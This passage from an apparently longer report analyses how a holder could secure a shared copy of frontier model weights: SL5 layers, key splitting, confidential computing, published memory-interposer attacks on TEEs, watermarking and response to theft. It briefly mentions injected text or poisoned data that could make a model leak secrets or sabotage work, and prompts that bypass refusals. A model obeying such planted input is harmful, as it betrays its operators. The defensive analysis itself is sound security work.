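Using different suppliers applies the same idea to equipment. Suppose an encryption device has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker knows about. With two identical devices in a row, the chance that both fail is still 5%, because the same flaw opens both, but with two unrelated devices it drops to 0.25%. In practice the gain may be smaller, since competing products often contain the same third-party software. Staff also have to learn two systems and may make more mistakes in setting them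 up.

Under RAND's demanding definition, an independent layer should stay secure even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. Three protections under one administrator account therefore don't count as three independent layers.

The number of layers rises quickly between SL3 and SL5 because stronger attackers get through each layer more often. If a state could get through any one layer half the time, it would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6%, and eight about 0.4%.

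These figures are for one route to the weights, and extra layers on that route don't protect the others. If the network defences have a 0.1% chance of failing but a forgotten backup is behind a single lock that fails 10% of the time, the overall risk is about 10.1%.

### The draft SL5 standard, applied to a holder

Thiergart and colleagues give the most detailed public plan for SL5. Their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) assumes an OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The non-profit task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

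This first version covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is written for AI companies, especially those close to fully automating their own research, so applying it to a holder takes some interpretation.

**Network.** The holder would need a network with no connection to any other network. Inside it, the weight enclave would occupy a single building and hold only the systems that run, fine-tune or study the model. All other systems would be outside the enclave but on the same closed network. In a hacking test, for example, the model would run inside the enclave, and the simulated company it attacks would be outside. Hardware would cap how much data could leave the enclave.

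Connecting two sites adds a lot of work. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link, and a protected conduit for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure rooms. The usual American rules for such rooms require the conduit only for unencrypted traffic. A holder with one copy can avoid much of this work by keeping everything on one site.

Incoming data needs checking too, because hostile text or poisoned training data could make a model leak secrets or sabotage work. Under the draft, all outside data waits in a separate area until automatic screening clears it, and people review whatever the screening flags. This works poorly for a hacking test, because the tasks are full of malicious code and testers may include prompts designed to get around the model's refusals. Staff would probably have to read much of the material themselves, which seems feasible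 for a few megabytes of tasks but less so if the testers also bring gigabytes of fine-tuning data.

**Facilities.** The rooms would have to follow the relevant parts of ICD 705, the US standard for places where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form one continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people would enter through a small space between two interlocking doors. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. It also puts the enclave's machines in shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

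A government holder may already have such rooms, but a room for reading documents probably lacks the power and cooling for 45 AI chips. A private partner would more likely have to build one, which its own security chief could then approve. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

**Machines.** Inside the enclave, the AI chips run only signed code, which carries a cryptographic mark showing who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. Nobody can write and run programs interactively there, and all new code has to pass testing first. If testing and signing took a day per change, a team that made one change at a time would get at most 30 changes in a 30-day test. Testers should therefore keep the program that talks to the model as simple as possible and put their own tools outside the enclave. The draft allows less thoroughly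 reviewed code to run there in confined environments.

Approved code can still be dangerous. RAND gives the example of a program that reads a single weight, which looks harmless but could extract the whole model if run once for every weight. The draft calls for protection against such combinations of permitted operations, but current chips cannot enforce it.

**Staff.** The draft divides staff into five tiers by how close they get to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and people in the top two tiers are also interviewed, along with their references. People in the third tier report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth also notify the company when they travel. Staff in the lowest tier are rescreened every 18 months, and those in the highest every 13 months.

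Only people in the highest tier may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people at a site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time staff, not counting cover for illness and holidays. At least one highest-tier custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

Government holders have an advantage in vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as "inherently limited" and think companies may need the government's help, for example through classified contracts. But coworkers can sometimes notice what vetting misses. According to a Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. A holder that brings in a temporary team for 30 days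 may lose some of this protection, because the team's members won't know how their coworkers normally behave.

**Suppliers.** The holder would keep a list of its suppliers, rank them by how much harm they could do, and check them continually. It would inspect important hardware for tampering and counterfeit parts, using X-rays among other methods, and test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. Contracts would require each supplier to impose the same rules on its own subcontractors. This partly makes up for a developer having no contract with the firm that maintains an agency's machines, because the agency can include the developer's terms in its own contract with that firm.

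The draft leaves three main questions open. The first is whether private vetting can be good enough, which is mostly a problem for companies. The second is whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, which doesn't matter to a holder that keeps the copy on one site. The third is how to detect hostile content reliably. Nobody can do this yet, and a holder that brings in its own tests can't avoid the problem.

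Some of the smaller open questions could affect a holder's plans more. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how low the outbound cap should be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time, or how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. The screening question would matter for a copy at the British institute.

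### One copy from delivery to deletion

Suppose an agency gets permission to keep the 1.8-trillion-weight model for 30 days. RAND would have several people approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the developer's head of security, and would let no more than 20 people make copies. The developer should also record the file's hash so that both sides can later identify exactly what it sent.

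The site can test its defences before the weights arrive. At SL4, a program inside the protected area repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, and a team looks for more creative ways out. A new holder could run these tests with a dummy file the same size as the weights, so the developer would lose nothing if the file got out.

**Transfer.** The developer sends the encrypted file on a physical drive and the key separately, with different people and preferably on a different day. The holder checks the file's hash on arrival. If the drive disappears, the developer can destroy the key and start again with a new one. This makes the loss much less serious, provided the encryption is sound and nobody has copied the key.

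**Key custody.** The draft suggests splitting a key so that no one person has it. A simple way is to generate a random number R as long as the key K and make two shares:

share 1 = R
share 2 = K ⊕ R

The operation ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Combining the shares with ⊕ recovers K, but either share alone gives no information about it. If the developer kept one share and the agency the other, neither could decrypt the stored file alone.

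If the developer and the agency each held part of the decryption key, the developer would have to provide its part whenever the machines restarted, and it could refuse. This would give it back some of the control it has over an ordinary account. But an agency that wanted its own copy to avoid depending on the developer would probably reject the arrangement. The agency could instead split the key between two of its own offices, which would protect against a rogue employee but not against the agency deciding to keep the model. Either way, the machine has the whole key once the model is running, so splitting the key mainly protects the stored file.

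At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering a lost key. Most organisations would fear this rule, because losing the key means losing the data. A holder of a shared copy would lose very little, since the developer still has the original and can send another.

**Storage.** From SL3 upwards, the weights should be kept on machines that no other project uses. The holder should store only one copy. A fine-tuned version counts as a new copy and needs the same approval and protection, and an entry on the same list. Someone focused on an experiment may forget this and save the fine-tuned version in an ordinary folder.

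**Daily use.** Most testers only need to send text to the model and read its answers, so they can use a simple program that does only this. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests a slightly wider interface that passes numbers into and out of the model without revealing the weights. People who study the model's internal activity may need to run their own code. They can do so either on a system with a strict limit on its total output or in an isolated room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. At SL3, RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the output-limited system and up to 50 to use the isolated room, though some of its experts thought that no more than the low tens of people should have any access to the weights.

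These rules exclude some popular software. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging and interpretability research need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to adapt the tools or work in the isolated room.

Results sometimes have to leave on a disk. For SL5, RAND recommends disks that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, which would be 36 gigabytes for this model. Even after compressing the weights to about 260 gigabytes, a thief would have to smuggle out eight disks.

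A log is useful only if an intruder can't edit it. SL4 therefore calls for hardware protection, such as a one-way data link to a separate machine that keeps the log. An intruder who takes over the servers can then stop sending new entries but can't delete the old ones.

Logs of complete conversations are also valuable to a thief. They contain the secret test questions, and the model's answers could help train an imitation. The agency won't want the developer to read these logs, but the developer has a legitimate interest in knowing what happened to the weights. One compromise is a second log that records only who unlocked the weights, when, and whether anyone made a copy. The developer could read that log without learning anything about the tests.

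The holder doesn't need to back up the weights. It should back up its tests and results, and make sure the automatic backup system can't reach the enclave. If a fire destroys the weights, the developer can deliver them again, and the test starts a few days late.

**Deletion.** When access ends, the quickest step is to destroy the key, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including any the holder has forgotten about. This doesn't affect decrypted copies or copies re-encrypted with another key, so the holder should also switch off the machines, clear any memory that keeps data without power, and destroy the disks.

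Proving this to the developer is harder. Its staff can watch the agency shred a disk and compare its serial number with the list from day one, but inspecting the disk cannot prove that nobody copied it on day 12. That evidence has to cover the whole 30 days and come from the access log, the outbound cap, the count of disks that entered and left, and the rule that nobody works alone. If the developer first asks about deletion on day 30, it is too late to start collecting this evidence.

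Even with complete records, the developer has to trust that the agency didn't arrange an exception for itself. An outside inspector with the right clearances could help, but the agency would have to agree to one.

### Whether a classified network is already enough

The classified networks that already protect the government's most sensitive secrets give a holder a good start, though an official might reasonably object that a model needs nothing more. These networks aren't connected to the internet, their users have clearances, and the rooms may already meet the standard a private company would have to meet. Government users can also get encryption equipment that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft sets for companies.

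RAND lists protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence as only one of several SL5 measures, which also include eight independent layers of defence and much stricter isolation. Thiergart and colleagues similarly plan to build SL5 on top of the Pentagon's requirements for classified cloud computing, because they think those requirements aren't enough on their own.

Classified networks exist mainly so that people can share documents, and thousands of users may need to search, copy and forward files. By contrast, hardly anybody needs to read a model's weights file, even if hundreds of people use the model. A holder of the weights can therefore forbid ordinary copying and cap the output. These restrictions would make a classified network almost useless for its usual work.

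The government also seems to think its own networks need stronger defences. Section 2 of the White House order gave officials 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems and the Department of War's networks. Mythos found flaws in classified systems within hours, which suggests the work was needed.

The best option is probably a separate enclave inside a classified facility, with its own administrators and no connection to the main classified network. The agency would still benefit from its guards and clearances without exposing the weights to everyone on that network.

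### Cost and feasibility

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that achieving all of it would probably take help from the national security community. Nothing public suggests that anyone has reached it since. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. Nevo, who wrote it, also led the RAND report, and so evidently doesn't consider SL5 permanently out of reach.

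A small test site should also be easier to secure than a developer. RAND was pessimistic partly about systems connected to the internet, and thought that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. A holder with a few dozen testers has no customers and doesn't need the internet. It also doesn't train new models from scratch, so it avoids moving huge amounts of data between sites. Time is a bigger obstacle, because suitable buildings and chips take years to prepare. A holder that receives a copy next month will have to use what already exists.

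These defences also slow daily work. According to Free Press Journal, Rosen thinks better security would require developers to isolate systems, tighten supply-chain controls and restrict what employees can see, and that this could slow the improvement of their models. Such delays harm a tester less, but each lost day matters in a 30-day window. If new code, incoming data and disks all have to wait for approval, the test may end before anyone has run the hardest tasks.

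An agency that can't reach SL5 can still take some of its cheaper measures, such as keeping the copy on one site, leaving it out of backups, separating the administrators' duties and destroying the disks afterwards. None of these requires new chips or a new building. Together they would probably stop many insiders and criminals, and make a state's attack slower and riskier.

Protecting the holder's copy far better than the developer's may also be poor value, because the least secure copy accounts for most of the total risk. If the leading developers are at SL3 or below, a state that finds the holder's copy too hard to steal can target the developer's instead.

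## Hardware that keeps weights encrypted from its operator

Encryption protects a weights file on a disk or on its way to the holder, but not while the model is running. To produce each token, the chips multiply their input by billions of weights, and ordinary chips can only do this if the weights are unencrypted. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a large language model. The machine therefore decrypts the weights when the model starts and keeps them unencrypted in memory while it runs. Anyone with full control of the machine's software can usually copy them from there. At a holder's site, that includes the holder's administrators and anyone who has stolen their passwords.

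A trusted execution environment is a hardware protection meant to keep a model's weights encrypted from the machine's operator, an approach engineers call confidential computing. Joint evaluations have used it to hide each side's secrets, and it could also protect a copy that a holder runs for a month.

### A protected run, step by step

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read everything inside them. In a protected run, the model's software sits in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

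The AI chips do most of the calculation, so they need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Blackwell chips join the same protected area. For a shared copy, a run would go roughly like this:

1. The holder starts the machine with software that the developer has approved. The processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads, and the AI chips start in a confidential mode.
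2. The processor and the AI chips each produce an attestation, signed with keys that their manufacturers vouch for. The processor's attestation contains the software's hash, and the AI chips' attestations confirm that they are in confidential mode.
3. The developer checks the signatures and compares the hash with the one it expected. It also checks that the attestation includes a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
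4. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this protected area can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the holder has a file it can't open.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads them onto the AI chips. The links between the chips carry only encrypted data.
6. Testers send in their prompts, and the answers leave by the route that the approved software allows.

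Even in this arrangement, the weights are probably unencrypted in the AI chip's memory. According to *CloakLM*, that memory holds them as plain numbers, and the chip only controls who can read them. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected systems in the cloud, instead describes Nvidia's confidential mode as extending memory encryption to the chip. *CloakLM* is probably right, because the chip rereads the weights for every token, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much.

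Protection also adds delay, which *CloakLM* puts at around 10–20%. Models too large for one rack are harder to protect, because Nvidia's protection doesn't encrypt traffic on the ordinary network between racks, and one unprotected machine in a group is enough to break the isolation. Nvidia's largest protected group is a single rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips, the NVL72, which should have room for the 1.8-trillion-weight model from the earlier example.

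### Keys that stop working on day 30

The main benefit for the developer is that the holder never has a readable copy of the weights. The holder's administrators can switch the machine off or delete the file, but they can't copy the weights to another machine and run them there. The developer can also stop supplying the key after an agreed date.

A machine that is already running has the key, so refusing to send it again wouldn't end access to the model. The approved software could request a new permission from the developer at regular intervals, and erase the key and the weights from memory if none arrived. The holder might tamper with the machine's clock, so it would be safer for each permission to cover a number of tokens, which the software can count itself. A permission for 1.1 billion tokens would last the 45 chips in the earlier example about a day. After the last permission ran out,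 the encrypted file and any forgotten backups would no longer open.

A site with no outside connection would need someone to carry these messages in and out, or a small device on site that issued them. The agency might also object, as it might to a split key, because the developer could end the test early during a dispute. A neutral party could prevent this by holding the permissions for all 30 days.

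Developers seem interested in this kind of control. Gekker and colleagues write that confidential computing makes it possible to run closed models on customers' own servers. They report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on protected systems for serving models. They add that there is still no common standard for checking attestations from different chips, so each developer has to build much of this itself.

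### What the chips leave exposed

An Nvidia AI chip in confidential mode has to work with a processor that has its own protected environment, and the developer's trust in the whole machine starts with that processor. Thiergart and colleagues point out in the draft SL5 standard that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the processor's environment to isolate its memory and verify its code. Someone who compromises the Intel or AMD processor can therefore get around Nvidia's protections without attacking the AI chip.

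Current chips also can't block harmful combinations of permitted operations, like RAND's example of reading one weight at a time. Someone could misuse a model's ordinary calculations in the same way. These involve multiplying an input x by a matrix of weights W, which is harmless in itself. But if x is 0 everywhere except for a 1 in position i, then

Wx = column i of W

Someone who could choose these inputs and read the raw results could copy a matrix with 16,000 columns in 16,000 permitted steps. Ordinary testers can't do this, because they only send and receive text. The danger comes from a compromised host that can send individual operations to the AI chip.

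Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The chip's built-in software could check that operations arrive in an approved order, or the developer could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak anything. Merging wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it may make the software harder to build. It is unclear whether either method would suit fine-tuning or research on a model's internal activity, where people keep changing which operations they need.

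The draft also criticizes commercial threat models, the lists of attacks a product is supposed to withstand, for excluding physical attacks. This exclusion has become much more worrying since 2025.

### Physical attacks for $1,000 or less

Server memory comes on removable modules that plug into the main circuit board. In the attacks below, researchers put a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its slot to monitor or interfere with the data passing between them. The costs given are for the researchers' equipment.

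| Attack | Disclosed | Cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under $50 | Protected memory on Intel machines, and false attestations on AMD |
| WireTap | 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from inside an AMD environment |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations on Intel, with a more limited effect on AMD |

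The figures for the first two come from Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment. The DDRop figure comes from SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. They built theirs for less than 1% of that, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes.

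TEE.fail works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An attacker who sees the encrypted data can recognise when a value repeats and gradually work out what it is. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection when it raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

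DDRop exploits a different weakness: the encryption hides the contents of memory but doesn't prove that they are up to date. Its interposer drops some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, as if it were new. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that someone can install the device in minutes and that it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. In principle, stale data could also interfere with a token limit by making the software read an old count.

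None of these four attacks took weights out of an AI chip, but a thief doesn't need to if the developer can be tricked into sending the decryption key to an unprotected machine. With a stolen attestation key, Chuang and colleagues signed false reports and ran AI-chip workloads without protection, and they still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting one from a different computer as their own. In the procedure above, a developer would find nothing wrong at step 3 and would send the decryption key at step 4.

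A thief could also take the key from a different genuine Intel server than the one meant to run the model, perhaps a second-hand one, and use it to sign reports for any machine. The developer can guard against this by accepting attestations only from a list of known processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several blockchain services have started to introduce them. A list would be easy to manage for a shared copy, because 45 AI chips at eight per server need only six servers. The developer could record the identity of every processor before delivery.

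### How the vendors replied

In response to the TEE.fail attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any fixes. Both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media.

This is probably partly because vendors can't do much about existing chips. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it was impossible to change the memory encryption with an update. When a fix is possible, a vendor may provide one even for an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers another attack that requires physical access. AMD considers this attack out of scope but still released updates against it as an extra layer of defence.

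Attacks that use only software are a more direct failure, because these products are supposed to stop a malicious host. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one against AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack changes how the machine routes data during startup, so that the machine skips some critical memory protections. The host can then read and change protected memory or forge attestations. An earlier attack, Fabricked, also interfered with this routing, and Tom's Hardware reported that it succeeded every time without physical access.

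The developer should therefore require the latest updates before releasing a key, and be ready to stop issuing permissions when researchers publish a new attack. Updates don't solve the problem of physical attacks, since TEE.fail worked on machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

### When the holder owns the building

The vendors' position is fairly reasonable for a commercial cloud. The customer worries mainly about hackers, other customers and the cloud company's administrators, and the machines are in a guarded data centre where few people can open them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it operates. A developer could then accept only machines that a trusted organisation had vouched for.

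But the customer still has to trust whoever hosts the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains that the design protects against the cloud company's software but assumes the company won't physically attack a running machine. If a government agency keeps the servers in its own building, the developer has to make the same assumption about the agency. Checking the servers' location wouldn't help, because the agency could attack them without moving them.

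The guards and rules at a classified facility make it hard for a foreign spy to bring in an interposer and attach it unseen. But they also keep out the developer's staff, who would be most likely to object if the agency opened a server.

Protected hardware in the agency's building should still stop most remote hackers and any administrator who can't enter the server room, and a rule against working alone should stop many dishonest technicians. It does much less against an agency that decides, as an institution, to keep the model. Such an agency controls the building, the software and the staff, and could afford much better equipment than researchers built for under $1,000. The power to withhold keys therefore works well against a holder that forgets to delete its copy, but poorly against one determined to keep it.

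A developer worried about this would do better to choose a site the holder doesn't control. A commercial data centre with a classified section might be acceptable to both sides, though they would have to trust the company that runs it. The developer could also seal the servers before delivery and inspect them when the test ends. That might deter an attack, but by the time the developer found a broken seal, the weights might already have been stolen.

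### Better protection for weights in use

Some of the proposed improvements would help with these problems, but few of them are ready to use.

| Measure | Status | Main limit for a shared copy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode on Nvidia's AI chips | On sale | Depends on the processor, and excludes physical attacks |
| Lists of approved processors | Early use by blockchain services | No help if the holder attacks a processor on the list |
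| *CloakLM* | Research prototype | Assumes that the host's software is trustworthy |
| AI chips that don't rely on the host processor | Research design (Ascend-CC), and a proposal in the draft SL5 standard | May not be available in time |
| Secure weight module | Proposal | Several years from production |

**Scrambled memory.** AI software normally stores a model's layers in order and in large continuous blocks, so someone who copies an AI chip's memory can work out which numbers belong where. *CloakLM*, the moving-target defence mentioned earlier, shuffles the order of the layers and scatters their contents across the memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It also fills the connection to the AI chip with extra traffic, which slows copying.

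The researchers tested the scrambling on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time.

That result is weak evidence for the scrambling, because the simulated thief tried to reassemble the pieces by testing different orders. The 32 pieces in 64 megabytes have about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, so this was bound to fail. A better thief would look for statistical clues about which pieces fit together, and the researchers didn't show how well the scrambling would withstand that attack.

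The overhead is small. Scrambling didn't measurably slow the model's answers, and each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per AI chip. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds longer for the 30-billion-parameter model. The paper reports this as about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but the figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion parameters better. At these rates, the 1.8-trillion-weight model would take between half an hour and a little over an hour longer to load through a single connection, and much less if several servers loaded it at once.

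The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. At that rate, copying the full memory of an 80-gigabyte chip would take around 13 minutes. That delay would not stop a thief who has 30 days, so most of the benefit has to come from the scrambling.

CloakLM doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware. The paper describes its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A holder normally controls the host at its own site, so CloakLM would do little there on its own. It would be more useful inside a confidential virtual machine, which could hide the map of the pieces from the holder. Each method would then cover some of the other's weaknesses.

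**AI chips that don't rely on the host.** Under the draft SL5 standard, the AI chip would control access to its own memory, and the host couldn't override it even with full administrator rights. The chip would have an identity key built in during manufacture. It would lock the host out before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before letting the host back in. It would also detect tampering, and might respond by erasing its data.

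Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, as evidence that an AI chip can operate without a trusted host processor. This would protect better against attacks like TEE.fail and DDRop, since the memory they interfere with would hold only encrypted weights. An attacker would have to attack the AI chip itself, which is probably much harder. But such features take years to develop, and buyers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

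Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's computation. It would have no operating system or hypervisor and would accept only a few fixed commands for running the model. With so little to attack, engineers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically. Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in similar devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, while a weight module would need the computing power of a full AI chip.

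The module's designers would aim for a slowdown of less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

Even a perfect module wouldn't suit every test. Its basic version would only run the model, so testers couldn't fine-tune it or study its internal activity. The module also couldn't prevent someone from training an imitation of the model on its answers. To counter this, Gekker and colleagues suggest hiding the model's reasoning, limiting the probabilities shown to users and adding a little noise to the answers. These measures would be sensible for ordinary customers, but safety testers often need the reasoning and the exact answers, so a module built for them would have to reveal more.

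## Tracing a stolen copy and responding to the loss

If a copy leaks despite these protections, the developer will want to know who lost it. If every holder has an identical copy, the developer can't tell from the leaked file. With forensic watermarking, the developer can hide a slightly different mark in each copy before delivery and keep a list of who received which one.

### How a mark works

A mark can consist of tiny changes to the weights. In a simplified version, the developer picks R weights in one layer and secretly gives each a sign, +1 or −1. To store a 1, it adds a small amount γ to every weight with a plus and subtracts γ from every weight with a minus. To store a 0, it does the opposite. It reads the bit later by multiplying each weight w_j by its sign c_j and adding up the results:

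S = Σ c_j w_j

The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving a random remainder of around σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The changes all push the sum in the same direction and add up to γR. Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, so the mark contributes 6σ√R, six times the typical remainder. With a million weights, each one changes by only 0.6% of σ, and the change is very hard to spot without the list of signs.

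They used this kind of mark to hide a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, recording when and where the copy originated. Computing the mark took about 0.1 seconds on one AI chip once the weights were in memory. A developer could therefore mark every copy separately, or even add a new mark each time a server loads the weights, which would help show when the theft happened.

After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole label. The code adds 64 check bits and can fix up to seven errors. If the layer stores only the label and check bits, 192 in total, a 3% error rate means about six errors, so the code could fix only about one more.

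Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and they marked only one layer, assuming that other layers would behave similarly. They also report no test of the mark against their own compression method, which involves more than 800 times as much retraining as the mark survived in their tests.

### Attempts to remove the mark

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested whether a different kind of mark could be removed. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The researchers trained a set of 64 small weight changes and merged a different selection of 16 into each customer's copy. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, these changes make the router pick particular experts. Each customer's label has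 16 positions with four possible values each, which gives 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different labels.

The developer can read the label from the router's choices or by comparing the weights with the unmarked original. Comparing the weights was much more reliable. When the researchers deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, reading the router's choices recovered only 69–77% of the positions, but comparing the weights still recovered all of them. Comparing the weights also recovered the full label after the weights were compressed to 3 bits each.

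A thief with several copies could average them to weaken the marks. With 100 customers, the researchers could still identify the source of every copy when up to 20 were averaged. With 10,000 customers, they could do so with up to five. A developer with six holders probably doesn't need to worry much about averaging.

Fine-tuning barely affected the mark, but the test ran for only 300 steps with two examples per step. The researchers also assumed that the thief lacked the resources for large-scale distillation, which means training a new model on the stolen model's answers. A state might be able to do this, and the researchers didn't test whether the mark would survive it.

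Their method also complicates safety testing. Marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's programming score fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. A tester with a marked copy could therefore underestimate the original model's abilities. Each copy also has its own hash, so the developer needs a record linking each copy to the model the public will use.

### When the thief keeps the model private

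The developer needs a sample of the stolen weights to read a mark in them. Liu and colleagues suggest getting one through a court order or from someone selling the stolen file. Neither option is likely to be available if a foreign intelligence service runs the model in its own data centre.

If the thief sells access to the model, the developer can buy an account and send it the secret triggers. Liu and colleagues recovered the full label in 234 of 240 trials, using 128 questions and only the text of the answers. But the test service always chose the most likely next token, which real services often don't do. The triggers are also odd strings of punctuation or invented words, so a careful thief might filter them out.

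The developer may have only text that the model wrote, such as a batch of phishing emails. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a mark in the weights that a detector can recognise from ordinary output. The detector still caught 60–66% of marked texts after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, and 79–81% after distillation into another model. This could show that a text came from a particular model or an imitation of it, but identifying the holder would require a distinguishable mark in each copy. If a hacker leaves behind only a few lines of code, that might not be enough to detect the mark.

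Watermarks help only if the thief publishes the weights, sells access or leaves enough text behind. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on logs, missing disks and whatever intelligence agencies learn about the thief.

### Is tracing worth the trouble?

Tracing a stolen model to the holder that lost it doesn't recover the weights or limit the harm from the theft. A watermark would also do little to deter a state that plans to keep the weights secret. Watermarks therefore shouldn't make a developer much more willing to share a model.

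These marks could still prevent some leaks by insiders. Mistral attributed its leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers", as Liu and colleagues note. Such an employee might hesitate if they knew the file would identify their employer and perhaps the day they copied it. The mark alone wouldn't identify the employee, but investigators could use it to determine which access logs to read.

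Marks also help the developer identify which of the six holders a copy leaked from. The other five can then keep their access, whereas an untraceable leak would put all six under suspicion and might lead the developer to cut them all off. Each holder also has more reason to pay for good security, because a leak can be traced to it. If the leaked file is the unmarked original, it probably came from the developer.

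A holder may reasonably ask whether the developer itself leaked the marked copy. The developer should therefore delete its own marked copies after delivery and give a neutral party the hash of each file. The hashes prevent the developer from changing its list afterwards, though these steps don't prove that nobody kept a copy. Since marking takes so little effort, it seems worth doing for any shared copy, provided that it doesn't distort the test results.

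### Misused accounts and stolen weights

A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Latta noted that the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview was "not model-weight theft", a distinction that determines which responses are possible.

If someone misuses an account, the developer can close it and read its logs to see what the person asked for. It can then warn specific victims and fix the filter that failed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that people had used to get help from Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

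The developer can even withdraw the whole model. Anthropic did this in June because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) shows that the government had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by mid-July.

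Nobody can recall stolen weights in this way, but if the thief has only an encrypted file, the developer or holder can still destroy the key. Otherwise the response has to focus on what the thief might do with the model.

The developer and the holder first need to find out what the thief took. The theft of a helpful-only version is more urgent than the theft of one with trained refusals, and half a file may be of very little use. They should also check whether any test records are missing.

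They should then warn the people most at risk. If the model is good at hacking, these include the makers of widely used software and operators of hospitals and power grids. The developer has the same model and may well have more chips than the thief, so it can search important software for flaws and send them to the vendors. Giving more defenders early access would speed this up, although each new account adds some risk of misuse.

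The developer should also repeat its hardest tests with fine-tuning and much larger budgets, especially if performance was still rising when the original test ended. If the new tests reveal another dangerous ability, the developer may have to warn different people.

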